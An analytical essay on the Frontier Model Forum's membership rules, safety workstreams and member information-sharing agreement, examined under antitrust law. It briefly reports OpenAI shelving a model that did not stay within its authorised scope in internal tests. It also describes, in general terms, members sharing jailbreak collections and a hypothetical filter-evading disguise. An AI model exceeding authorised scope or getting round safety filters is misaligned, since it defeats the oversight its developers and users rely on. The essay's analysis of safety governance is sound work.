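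The reply that the criteria are objective and open to applicants is therefore partly right. The safety list is specific enough for a firm to prepare for, and the Forum invites enquiries about membership. But an organisation run by the firm's competitors still judges whether it is "frontier" and whether it has provided enough evidence.

Keeping a developer out of a body it had to join to do business would do far more damage than keeping it out of the Forum. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that three of the Forum's members are planning a separate body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Most brokers that deal with the public must belong to FINRA.

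Courts have also examined procedure more closely where an industry body polices its own market. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a nonmember broker without telling him why or letting him respond. The Court held the exchange liable because nothing in the securities laws justified denying him an explanation and a chance to respond.

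### Do members' actions meet the safety criterion?

Members have also changed their behaviour since joining. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy, which had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise no longer applies when Anthropic does not have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

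Anthropic's decision to abandon its promise probably doesn't breach the Forum's safety criterion, though it looks like a step away from it. The Forum requires evidence of reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". Deployment means releasing a model to users, and the promise was about developing one. The word "may" also means that a company needs only a process that could delay a release. Anthropic could continue training a model without adequate safeguards and still truthfully say that its reviews might delay the launch.

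In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI tested the model before release and suspended deployment after a worrying result, which is very close to what the criterion describes. This is better evidence than any policy document, because holding back a flagship model costs money. It doesn't show that OpenAI will do the same next time, or that its Forum membership influenced the decision.

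So the criterion can tell a firm with some kind of release review from one with none, but it gives very little indication of how cautious the firm is. It also leaves out what happens before release, when a model that misbehaves during internal testing can do damage without being deployed. The White House accord's signatories at least tried to deal with this by promising controls to keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways.

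A stricter criterion would create its own legal problems. If the Forum threatened to expel members that refused to hold back a model that failed a common test, six competitors would be using membership to control when each of them releases products, and a court might well see that as an agreement to restrict output. The vague "may" leaves the decision to each company, which weakens the criterion as a safety standard but avoids the greatest legal risk under Section 1. Requiring members to publish the results of their release reviews would be legally safer for the Forum than requiring them to act on those results in a set way, and it would still give customers and regulators more information than the present wording does.

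### Who decides

The Forum has not published a procedure for applying its membership criteria. The membership page gives an email address for enquiries but does not specify who assesses the evidence, whether the board votes, how large a majority an applicant needs, or whether a rival with a grievance against the applicant must step aside. Nor has the Forum explained whether it gives reasons for a refusal, hears appeals, checks that existing members still meet the criteria, or can expel one that doesn't. The annual report summarises the criteria but does not describe a procedure.

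The Forum must have some membership rules, because Delaware law requires a corporation without shareholders to state its conditions of membership in its certificate of incorporation or its bylaws. The details are more likely to be in the bylaws, which, unlike the certificate, are not filed publicly.

Under *Northwest*, the lack of a public procedure doesn't make a refusal illegal, but it would make one harder to defend. The Forum would have to show afterwards that it had applied its criteria consistently, even though the applicant had never seen how they worked. It could reduce that risk with little effort by naming the benchmarks it uses, having staff or outside experts assess the evidence before the board sees it, and giving a refused firm written reasons. It could also review all six current members on the same form every few years.

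## Framing the workstreams around severe risks and shared methods

Experts from the Forum's member companies meet mainly in workstreams, which are standing programmes that each cover one subject. The choice of subjects matters under Section 1 because it determines what competitors have reason to discuss. For example, biologists comparing tests for bioweapons knowledge have little reason to mention prices or launch dates.

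The Frontier Model Forum listed four workstreams in its December 2025 annual report. By March 2026, its website menu listed a fifth, on nuclear security.

| Workstream | Problem | Who takes part besides member firms | Main publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Bio | Models could make biological attacks easier or enable new ones | Experts in the life sciences, AI and global security | Types of evaluation (December 2024), reporting tiers (March 2025), thresholds (May 2025), safeguards (July 2025), AI agents and biological tools (July 2026) |
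| AI-Cyber | Models could help attackers as well as defenders | Specialists in network security, cryptography, threat detection and incident response | AI for cyber defence (November 2024), managing advanced cyber risks (February 2026), jailbreak ratings (November 2026) |
| AI Security | Frontier AI systems are valuable targets for attackers | Cybersecurity professionals and AI researchers | Basic security practices (July 2024), security for AI agents (June 2026) |
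| Frontier AI Frameworks | Developers need sound ways to assess and manage severe risks | Organisations with experience of safety frameworks, researchers, policymakers | Briefs on thresholds and on the parts of a framework (2024 and 2025), four technical reports (2025) |
| AI-Nuclear | Attackers could use models to target nuclear or radiological sites | Specialists in nuclear security, non-proliferation and disarmament | Research update (January 2026) |

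None of the five workstreams has a commercial subject, and none is dedicated to models that act outside their developers' control, although the 2025 agreement lists model autonomy as a capability of concern. The Forum has dealt with that problem in other work, such as a January 2026 brief on whether developers can monitor a model's written reasoning.

The nuclear workstream is the furthest from informing decisions about models. In 2025 it held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) gives the preliminary results but sets no thresholds. Experts thought an attacker's main obstacle was getting nuclear material rather than knowledge, so it might be more useful to stress-test the security of nuclear sites than the capabilities of models.

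Outsiders at these meetings also reduce the legal risk a little. According to VCDNP's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, an Interpol analyst spoke at a joint panel in December 2025, and rival firms are unlikely to discuss launch dates in front of such a guest. The outsiders are not entirely independent, since VCDNP's *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025) acknowledges that the Forum funded the workshop series. Some of the Forum's work also involves fewer outsiders. Its February 2026 report on cyber risks, for example, drew on discussions among its member firms' own experts.

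### Cautious wording, larger aims

Eight of the 18 issue briefs that the Frontier Model Forum had listed by September 2026 have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in the title. Its technical reports also make modest claims. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), for example, is meant as "a snapshot of current practices", not a description of any one organisation's methods.

This caution has some legal value. A taxonomy of tests gives developers a common vocabulary but leaves each free to choose which tests to run and what to do about the results. Describing the whole field also reveals less about any one company than describing its own procedures would.

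The workstreams' stated aims go further. One aim of the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* is to create "standardized evaluation protocols and reporting requirements". Its *AI-Cyber Workstream* seeks "common approaches to capability and risk thresholds". A lawyer suing the members would quote these aims without the disclaimers.

### The reporting tiers: what to publish about a biosafety test

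Developers test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Publishing the results lets other researchers check them, but it can also show an attacker what to ask and which model to use. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* proposed sorting the information into three tiers.

| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs there |
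|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested, sample tasks, main findings, results on public benchmarks, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, techniques used to enhance the model for the test |
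| Private | The developer and others who need the information to act, such as a national security agency | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private datasets |

The Forum calls the recommendations "general rather than absolute", and the right tier for several items depends on what the developer finds. For example, a developer would normally publish its main findings, but not a finding that confirms a new biological threat. Information can also move between tiers. A specific weakness starts in the private tier, but the developer may share it more widely after fixing it or after a set period, such as 12 months.

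Many of the experts wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model for testing, because a weak attempt to draw out dangerous abilities can make a model look safer than it is. Others worried that these details would help attackers. The experts reached no consensus, so the Forum put the details in the middle tier. Some experts also argued for more openness whenever a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need the evidence to check the claim.

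The information developers withhold is the difficult part under competition law. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's case against dentists who had jointly refused to send insurers the X-rays they wanted for checking whether treatment was necessary. The Court rejected the dentists' argument that withholding the X-rays protected patients. A hospital choosing between two models might similarly want to know which one failed a safety test. If six developers agreed to hide such results, they would be jointly withholding information that customers use to compare products.

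The tiers are easier to defend than the dentists' refusal because each developer still decides what to publish, it should disclose most of the listed items, and the reason for secrecy is specific. The weakest point is the advice not to draw attention to especially vulnerable models, which protects the public but also spares the models' developers embarrassment. The Forum limits this problem by recommending that reports name models that are already publicly available.

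Early practice doesn't suggest that members were following a shared method. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the other two left out. This evidence is limited because the tiers were only weeks or months old at the time.

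### The biosafety threshold: when a model needs more scrutiny

A threshold in a developer's safety framework marks the point at which a model's abilities call for extra assessment or safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) reports an "emerging industry consensus" on one such threshold. A model crosses this threshold if, compared with other available resources, it would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat.

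The Forum prefers such capability thresholds to thresholds based on computing power or the probability of an attack. Computing power is easy to measure, but a model trained with more of it isn't necessarily more dangerous. The probability of an attack would measure risk directly, but nobody can estimate it reliably.

The brief's appendix sets out the members' own thresholds. They share the general idea but differ in whom they are worried about and in the baseline for comparison:

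| Firm | Whose abilities the model would increase | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Online resources as of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | None stated |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Publicly available research or tools |
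| Microsoft | At "critical", a low-skilled actor | None stated |
| OpenAI | At "high", anyone with a basic technical background in the field | Tools available in 2021 |

The Forum leaves the choice of baseline open, but that choice can change whether a model crosses a threshold. A new model that is much more helpful than anything available in 2021, but only slightly better than the free tools now online, could cross a threshold with a 2021 baseline and stay below one that uses current tools. A fixed year keeps the standard from slipping as public tools improve, but it may become less useful as the general level of risk changes.

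It also leaves "significant" undefined, so each developer decides how much help counts as significant. The Forum recommends drawing evidence from several tests and lists five abilities that would be strong warning signs, including troubleshooting laboratory protocols and carrying out biological research autonomously. It does not specify which combination is enough.

### How close this comes to a joint condition on release

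The brief can be read as a description of what six firms had already decided. They had reasons outside the Forum to adopt thresholds. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to set thresholds in advance and to be ready to pause development or deployment if the matching safeguards were missing. All six members made similar public commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Government encouragement would not excuse an illegal agreement, but it helps explain why the frameworks would look alike without one.

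Under the brief, crossing the threshold should mainly inform a firm's decision about further assessment or safeguards. There is no common waiting period, and the Forum does not describe any way to check whether members comply or to punish those that don't.

If the brief is read as an agreement, each firm can expect its rivals to slow down at about the same point. Extra safeguards take time to build and test, so even a mild consequence can delay a launch. A firm that adopts the threshold alone risks losing customers to a less careful rival, and a shared threshold reduces that risk. Two Frontier Model Forum publications connect thresholds with release more directly. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* explains that they "inform key decisions about further model development and deployment". *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) goes a little further and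 describes thresholds as helping to determine "when development and/or deployment should be restricted".

*Allied Tube*, the case in which steel-conduit makers packed a vote on a safety code, gives this reading some support. The Supreme Court observed that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make, distribute or buy certain kinds of products. If the Forum's members all accept that a model past the threshold needs a certain safeguard, they have arguably agreed not to sell it without one.

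The same opinion also contains the best defence, which is that safety standards can be good for competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure stops members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. Courts therefore usually apply the rule of reason to such standards, but they treat joint efforts to enforce a standard more strictly. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas burners alleged that an association had unfairly refused its seal of approval and that gas companies in the association would not supply customers who used the burners. The Court let the claim go ahead under the per se rule.

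Non-binding advice carries much less antitrust risk. In *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989), eye surgeons sued their professional body for calling a new operation "experimental" and urging caution. The federal appeals court ruled for the academy because its members remained free to perform the operation. The biosafety brief is more like the academy's statement than like the gas companies' refusal to supply.

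The May 2025 text is therefore better read as description, mainly because the firms' thresholds still differ and each firm decides what follows. But the Forum has suggested reducing those differences. In the brief, it said a consensus on the meaning of "significant" might be useful, and a month later it wrote in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that baselines might benefit from "harmonized practices and approaches across industry".

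A common baseline would be fairly safe under competition law, since it would let customers compare developers' claims. Combined with a common meaning of "significant" and a common rule against release, it would amount to a joint condition on release. The present vagueness is a problem for AI safety, though, because two developers can get the same test result and honestly reach opposite conclusions. Competition law leaves room for a more precise definition, provided that each firm still decides separately what to do when a model meets it.

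### The 2026 publications

In the February 2026 cyber report, the Forum found a consensus on two thresholds: whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out a whole attack on its own. Members measure these abilities differently. The report gives a partial list of nine public benchmarks that members cite, and seven of the nine are each cited by only one member. If members had secretly agreed on a common release test, they would probably have more tests in common.

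The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) covers AI agents that can operate specialised biology software. The Forum warns that agents may lower the skill needed to use such tools and may help experts design worse threats. Its suggestions include logging, human review and giving trusted users access first. Early access for trusted users affects who can buy a product and when, so it would be risky as a joint rule. The Forum suggests only that developers may consider it.

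The November 2026 jailbreak framework is closest to an ordinary technical standard. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of abilities it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Frontier Model Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. A common score helps each firm decide which weakness to fix first, but it doesn't set a deadline for fixing it.

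Anthropic had earlier published a draft severity scale, which the Forum did not mention in its announcement. A standard that starts from one member's method can favour that member, so public comment is a useful safeguard. Public comment may not be enough to qualify for protection under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, which limits damages against standards bodies that notify the government. The Act requires open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. It does not protect the companies that take part.

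### Telling description from agreement

The verbs are a good place to start when reading a new brief. "Frameworks typically include" states a fact, and "developers may consider" leaves a choice. "Members will not deploy" would be a promise between rivals, and "members should not deploy" would need a close look. "Consensus" can mean either that experts share an opinion or that companies have agreed on a course of action. The next sentence usually shows which meaning applies, because it discusses either what a test measures or what a firm must do with the result.

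A table that shows members' policies side by side, with their differences intact, is reassuring, as is a footnote that records disagreement, as in the reporting tiers. A release date, a minimum delay or a duty to report back to the other members would be a reason for concern, since none of these is needed to describe a method.

Careful wording can't rule out an unwritten understanding, so it also helps to watch what the firms do after a brief appears. If all six rewrote their frameworks within a few weeks to adopt the same number and the same rule on release, a court would want to know what their experts had said to one another in the workstream. Changes made at different times, for reasons each firm had published, would be less suspicious.

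## What the 2025 agreement lets members share and how they may use it

The workstreams mostly produce public documents, while the March 2025 agreement governs what member firms tell one another in private. Outsiders can see only the Forum's descriptions of the agreement, which are fairly detailed about what kinds of information a firm may share and how a recipient may use it, but contain almost nothing about how the firms enforce these limits.

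### From a mandate to a signed agreement

The founders gave the Forum a mandate to create secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks, but it started with the companies. It spent a year working with the members' experts and lawyers to settle what the firms could share and to establish what it called "necessary legal protections". The Forum has not described those protections, but a contract of this kind would normally include a duty of confidentiality and terms on who owns the material exchanged.

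The trial notifications about Anthropic's jailbreak findings and OpenAI's threat reports date from this period. They could show whether the Forum could find the right researchers at each company and whether those researchers used the notices, but not whether a firm would share information its rivals lacked, because the material was already public.

All six firms had signed by 28 March 2025, when the Forum announced the agreement. Some of the practical work seems to have come afterwards. In a February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum reported that it had spent the past year designing and introducing protocols and policies for each kind of information. It also wrote that members had shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols", and that this had supported their efforts to make their models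 safer.

A jailbreak repository is presumably a collection of working attacks, and the update mentions "artifacts" as well as information. Members therefore probably share material that engineers can run against their own models, which is more useful than a summary but more dangerous if it leaks.

The Forum has also used the agreement to develop shared resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose, such as a detailed question about how a virus infects cells. The resources include test datasets and documents on emerging practice for model outputs. This goes beyond exchanging warnings, since the shared documents could affect which questions all six firms' models will answer.

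Outsiders can't easily judge how well the sharing works. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results promising and credited the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it didn't describe any of them. Confidentiality is a fair reason to leave out details, because an account of a particular repair could point attackers to a firm that had not yet made it. It is a weaker reason to leave out summary figures. The number of reports in a year, or the typical time between a report and a repair, would be of little use to an attacker and would give the public a much clearer idea of the results than the brief does.

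### Voluntary, for members, and a "side agreement"

The Forum calls the agreement voluntary, and no law required the firms to sign it. It also told a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. Incident reporting, as the Forum uses the term, is a formal notice that a company sends to a public authority after a serious event, usually because a law or order requires it. Information sharing is continuous, goes in several directions, and happens before anything has gone wrong. The Forum recommends keeping the two separate, because a company that expects a private warning to trigger a legal duty to report will share less.

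It is less clear whether signatories must share anything. The Forum writes that the agreement "enables" them to share, which suggests that it doesn't compel them. If so, a firm could receive its rivals' warnings without sending any. In a group of six, the others would probably notice and might share less themselves, but that would leave every firm worse informed. The limits on use are probably binding. According to the May brief, recipients may apply shared information "only within defined categories", and such a rule would have little effect if it were optional.

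When it announced the agreement, the Forum restricted sharing to its member firms, excluding governments and other developers, although it has since made plans to include some of them. In testimony to the House on 4 June 2026, Meserole contrasted the Forum's multilateral channel for industry with the bilateral arrangements that individual developers have with government agencies (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

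In the written version of that testimony, Meserole called the arrangement a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" to which all members are party. He did not explain the term, but lawyers generally use it for a separate contract that sits beside a main one, which here would be the terms of membership. If he meant it that way, a company could belong to the Forum without signing, and the firms could amend the agreement without changing the bylaws. A company might also be able to sign without joining, and so receive warnings without paying dues or taking a board seat.

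### Three kinds of information

Under the agreement, anything a firm shares must relate to one of three categories, which the Forum has defined in nearly the same words since 2025.

| Category | The Forum's definition | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Flaws that may compromise the safety, security or intended functionality of frontier AI models | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning, other attempts to get round safeguards |
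| Threats | Threats directed at unauthorised access to frontier AI models, or at manipulating them | Possible attackers, attack vectors, cyber-threat indicators |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities of frontier AI that could cause large-scale harm to society | Abilities related to CBRN threats, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy |

Some of the examples are technical terms. An adversarial input is crafted to make a model misbehave, and data poisoning means planting harmful examples in a model's training data. An attack vector is the route an attacker takes into a system. Cyber-threat indicators are traces that help others recognise the same attacker, such as the address of a server the attacker uses.

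The definition of vulnerabilities is broad on its own. A model that makes mistakes in long division has a flaw in its "intended functionality", but rivals have no safety reason to discuss it. The Forum describes the agreement more narrowly, as covering matters unique to frontier AI and as a way to manage key risks to national security and public safety. Whether the contract itself contains that restriction is unknown.

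The definition of threats, by contrast, covers threats to models but leaves out most threats that people pose by using them. Sandra Joyce, who heads threat intelligence at Google, told the same House subcommittee about criminals who used an AI model to help find and exploit a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about (Joyce 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). They planned to use it on a large scale, but Google warned the maker in time. The criminals' target was another company's software, so their plan doesn't fit the definition of a threat to frontier AI. The case would fall under vulnerabilities if they had to trick the model into helping, and the closest category would be capabilities of concern if the model simply helped when asked.

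Another of Joyce's examples fits easily within the agreement. Criminals tampered with widely used software packages, which may have exposed the secret keys customers use to reach AI services. Someone with a stolen key has unauthorised access to a model, and other developers would benefit from indicators that identify the thieves.

Members probably don't apply the definitions this literally, since shared information only has to "relate to" a category. The February 2026 list supports that reading, because it shows that firms have shared enhanced safety protocols, which are defences rather than flaws, threats or dangerous abilities. It would be perverse to let engineers describe a weakness but not the remedy. But "we are holding back the next version until the filter works" also relates to a vulnerability, so the limit on subject matter doesn't exclude it, even though a rival could use that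 information to plan its own launch.

### "Capability advances" or "capabilities of concern"

The Forum's announcement is inconsistent about the third category. Its opening sentence describes sharing information about threats, vulnerabilities and "capability advances" unique to frontier AI, while its list of categories has "capabilities of concern". The Forum's standing page on the agreement uses the narrower phrase throughout, and the February 2026 update has "concerning capabilities" in its introduction and "capabilities of concern" in its list. A footnote to Meserole's testimony uses a broader phrase than any of these, describing a private channel for information about "frontier AI capabilities".

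Writing better software, answering faster and understanding more languages are all capability advances. If the agreement covered all of these, six competitors could tell each other most of what they planned to sell next without breaching it. The narrower phrase covers an ability only if it could cause large-scale harm. The Forum uses that phrase wherever it defines the categories, so it is more likely to match the contract, and the broader wording is probably loose drafting in the press text.

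Even the narrower phrase covers much that also matters to products. Model autonomy is on the Forum's list, but the ability to work for long periods without supervision is also a main selling point of AI agents. Skill in cyberattacks is similar. To show that recent progress in cyber capabilities was predictable, Meserole cited scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary software engineering. Forecasters in early 2025 had expected the best score to rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models reached around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for its Mythos model. If software engineering is a fair guide to cyber capabilities, rivals can also use a warning about a new model's hacking skills to estimate roughly how good a programming assistant it will be.

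### What recipients may do with it

A limit on subject matter applies when a firm decides what to send, and anyone with the message can check compliance by reading it. A limit on use applies to what recipients do with the message afterwards, which can't be checked from the message itself. Only a limit on use can distinguish between a rival using a shared list of jailbreaks to repair its model and using the same list to persuade a customer to leave the firm that supplied it.

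The May 2026 brief describes nine covered uses. The table's third column shows the wording that limits each to safety or security.

| Covered use | What a recipient may do | Restrictive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection systems; develop threat intelligence, such as profiles of attackers | "solely" for safety and security purposes |
| Safe development of models | Inform safety-specific development practices, for example by generating synthetic data for fine-tuning to address known safety gaps | No "solely", "only" or "limited to" |
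| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats | "limited to" safety and security incidents |
| Model evaluations | Inform evaluations, including automated benchmarks and red-teaming | "limited to" identifying and mitigating safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Improve defences against known attack methods | for safety and security purposes "only" |
| Safety research | Advance research that promotes responsible development and enables independent capability and safety evaluations | No "solely", "only" or "limited to" |
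| Safety guidance development | Inform internal policies, governance frameworks and compliance procedures "directly related" to AI safety and security | No "solely", "only" or "limited to" |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Improve systems that detect odd behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse | for safety and security purposes "only" |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems | "limited to" safety and security assessments |

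Six rows have an explicit restriction, but the rows on safe development, safety research and safety guidance do not. This difference may not matter, since the table is a summary and the Forum describes all nine uses as oriented towards making frontier AI safer. The names of those three uses also limit them to safety to some extent. But a recipient accused of misusing a warning would probably try to justify its actions under one of those three rows, because they are the least restrictive.

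Safe development is the hardest of the permitted uses to police. Suppose a firm receives several hundred borderline chemistry questions that a rival's model handled badly. It uses a machine to generate thousands of similar examples, known as synthetic data, and fine-tunes its own model by training it further on them, so that it refuses the dangerous requests and answers the harmless ones. The model becomes safer, but it also becomes better at chemistry and less likely to refuse a paying chemist needlessly. Both effects come from the same training run, so nobody can remove the commercial benefit and keep the safety benefit.

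Google's practice suggests that this overlap is normal. Joyce testified that her group passes lessons from countering malicious activity directly to engineers at Google DeepMind, who apply them in the filters around a model and "deep within core model architecture". This practice is sensible, and she wasn't describing information from the Forum. But if warnings from rivals take the same path, the people who design the next model must also be told the conditions on using those warnings.

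The best available test is probably whether the training addressed what the brief calls "known safety gaps". A firm has a good case that it stayed within the agreement if it can show a record of the gap from before the training run, the examples it built to close the gap, and safety results from before and after. Showing only that its model got better would be weak evidence.

The row on threat detection also looks stricter than it is, because security is a business purpose as well as a safety one. Google, for example, offers companies services to defend them against AI-enabled attacks. If it used a rival's indicators to improve one of those services, it could truthfully say that the purpose was solely security. The row on vulnerability assessments rules this out for those assessments by referring to an organisation's "own systems", but the row on threat detection has no such phrase. Wide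 use of attack indicators may well be good for the public, but it might make a member that sells no security products slower to share them.

A limit on use also works better for files than for facts that people remember. A firm can store a file of jailbreaks on a separate system, open it to a few engineers and log who reads it. But an executive who learns that a rival's next model is unusually strong will still know it when choosing a release date, even if they sincerely try to set it aside. For that kind of information, the agreement has to rely mainly on the sender leaving it out.

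### An invented case: a weakness that several models share

Two made-up cases show how the limits might work. In the first, Firm A discovers that disguising a request in a certain way gets it past the filter that should stop the firm's model from helping with cyberattacks. Its engineers try the disguise on other firms' public models, and it works on two of them.

This is a vulnerability under the Forum's definition, which lists jailbreaks as its first example. The recipients could check their own systems for the weakness, strengthen their filters, add the disguise to their tests, search their logs for people who had already used it, and fine-tune their models to recognise it. At least five of the nine covered uses would apply.

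Firm A can decide what to send by asking what another engineer needs for the repair. That person needs the disguise itself, the kinds of request it unlocks, a rough idea of how often it works, and any remedy that Firm A has tried. They don't need:

- the name of the unreleased model on which Firm A first noticed the problem;
- the date on which Firm A plans to release the repaired version;
- the computing power that the new filter uses, which would help a rival estimate Firm A's costs;
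- the name of the customer whose security team reported the weakness.

Firm A should also send each affected rival only the results for that rival's own model. A table of all the models' results would show each recipient how good its competitors' safeguards were, which would be useful to its sales staff.

Firm A must also choose when to send the warning. Waiting until it has repaired its own model leaves the two rivals exposed, but sending the warning at once gives five competitors a working attack on its product. One of the better arguments for the conditions on use is that they make early warning less risky.

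Firm A could use the Forum's draft jailbreak scale to convey the urgency. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that assessors score four dimensions from zero to three. On capability gain, a zero means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, and a three means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as one without safeguards. A three on ease of discovery means anyone can look the technique up. Capability gain matters most to the final rating, so a jailbreak that is easy to find but adds nothing new can wait for an ordinary repair. The Forum advises against relying on the draft during the comment period.

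Scores can also reveal how capable a firm's unreleased models are. The scale compares a jailbroken model with what attackers can already get, so if an unreleased model scored a high capability gain, rivals would learn that it was better at cyberattacks than anything on the market. Firm A could safely send a score for a public model, since its rivals can test that model themselves, but it should be cautious about sending one for a model they have never seen.

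Misuse in this case would often leave evidence outside the company responsible. If a recipient's sales staff told a bank about the weakness, the bank would probably ask Firm A. If a recipient ran the jailbreak against Firm A's model, Firm A could find the attempts in its logs, because it knows which examples it sent. Firm A could also give each recipient slightly different harmless examples, so that it could trace a leaked copy to its source. A recipient that used the information properly would have evidence of that, such as new test cases and a dated record of the repair.

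### An invented case: a dangerous ability in an unreleased model

In the second case, Firm B is testing a model it hopes to release in a few months. In a controlled trial, people with little laboratory training solve problems in producing a dangerous pathogen much better with the model than with the internet alone. Firm B expects its rivals' next models to have a similar ability and would like to warn them before they find out from an incident.

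The finding is a capability of concern. A recipient could use it to plan an evaluation of its own next model, revise its internal safety policy, and prepare to monitor for and respond to misuse of such an ability. The row on safeguards fits less well, because it covers defences against known attack methods, and an ability to give good biological advice isn't an attack method. A firm that wanted to build a new filter would have to rely on the rows on monitoring or safe development. The drafters probably didn't intend this gap, but it shows that they wrote several of the uses with jailbreaks in mind.

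Firm B needs to remove more than Firm A did. It should leave out the model's name, its release date, the computing power used to train it and the drug company waiting for early access. It should also leave out how the model acquired the ability, because a rival could use the same data or training method to build a better biology product, and the information would be dangerous if it leaked. Similarly, the Forum's reporting tiers for biosafety tests place training data in the private tier but allow developers to share detailed test methods with one another.

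Firm B could still usefully describe the type of task, the number of participants and their background, the approximate size of the effect, and how much work it took to draw the ability out of the model. It should also state the baseline, meaning the tools it compared the model with, because "much better" has no clear meaning without one. But the baseline could reveal the sender, because members' published thresholds use different ones. A message that compared the model with tools available in 2021, for example, would effectively identify OpenAI.

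Anonymity is weak with six members, since a recipient knows that the warning came from one of the other five and can usually narrow the list. Even if names and dates are removed, the recipient still learns the main commercial fact, that a competitor has a strong new model on the way.

Firm B could reduce the problem by circulating the test method without its own score and recommending that every member run the test on its most capable model. The others might guess why Firm B had taken an interest in the test, but they would learn much less than they would from a score, and they would get evidence about their own models, which is what they need most. The drawback is that a test without a result seems less urgent. A busy team might put it off for a month and release a model with the same ability in that time.

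Misuse would be much harder to see than in Firm A's case. Suppose a recipient postpones its next launch by two months. It may have used the time to run the test and build safeguards, which the agreement allows. It may also have relaxed because it now expects safety work to delay Firm B, which is not a covered use. Customers would see the same delay either way. The difference would appear only in the company's own records: the launch date it had planned before the warning, who read the warning, which tests followed, and whether the delay matched the time the new safeguards took.

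A recipient is safer if it keeps Firm B's message within its safety team. If the team runs the test and finds the same ability, it can take that result to the meeting that sets the release date, so that the company decides on evidence about its own product. If the test finds nothing, the people who plan launches don't need to hear about Firm B's model.

### Terms the Forum has not described

The Forum has not published a list of topics to avoid, which an engineer following these steps would want. Its descriptions cover what members may share and why, but none of them excludes prices, customers, computing power or release dates. Mondaq notes that the federal agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity dealt with technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, and contrasts this with information on price, output, customers, costs and strategic plans. A one-page exclusion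 list could follow that division. The agreement may well contain such a list already, and if it does, publishing it would not hurt the members.

The Forum has not explained what happens to a firm that breaks the rules. The sender could presumably sue for breach of contract, but a lawsuit would risk exposing the weakness it wanted to keep private. The other members could stop sending warnings to the offender, but that would also harm the offender's users. Suspending the offender from the channel until it had explained itself and corrected the misuse might be more proportionate, but would require a procedure for deciding who was at fault.

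No public rule limits how long recipients may keep shared information. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* reports on talks in September 2026 about a legally binding deal in which the two companies would probe each other's commercial models without retaining the data they obtained. The Forum's members would struggle to accept the same term, because a jailbreak collection is most useful when engineers can run it again on each new model. They could keep the tests and delete the original messages, especially any that describe an unreleased product. Information already used in fine-tuning is harder to withdraw, and the Forum doesn't explain what a firm must delete if it leaves.

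Having lawyers check every message would slow down jailbreak warnings, where hours may matter and the legal risk is low. Members could use a standard form for those warnings and have lawyers review anything about an unreleased model, but it is also unknown whether they do.

The May brief only partly covers who sees the information inside each firm. According to the brief, the Forum's narrow scope allows it to bring together the teams that work directly on technical solutions. But the brief describes no rule that keeps the information from product managers or executives, and the firms' commercial links make such a rule more important. Amazon, for instance, develops its own models and is also a major investor in Anthropic. A warning from OpenAI could interest the people who manage that investment, who have no part in fixing models.

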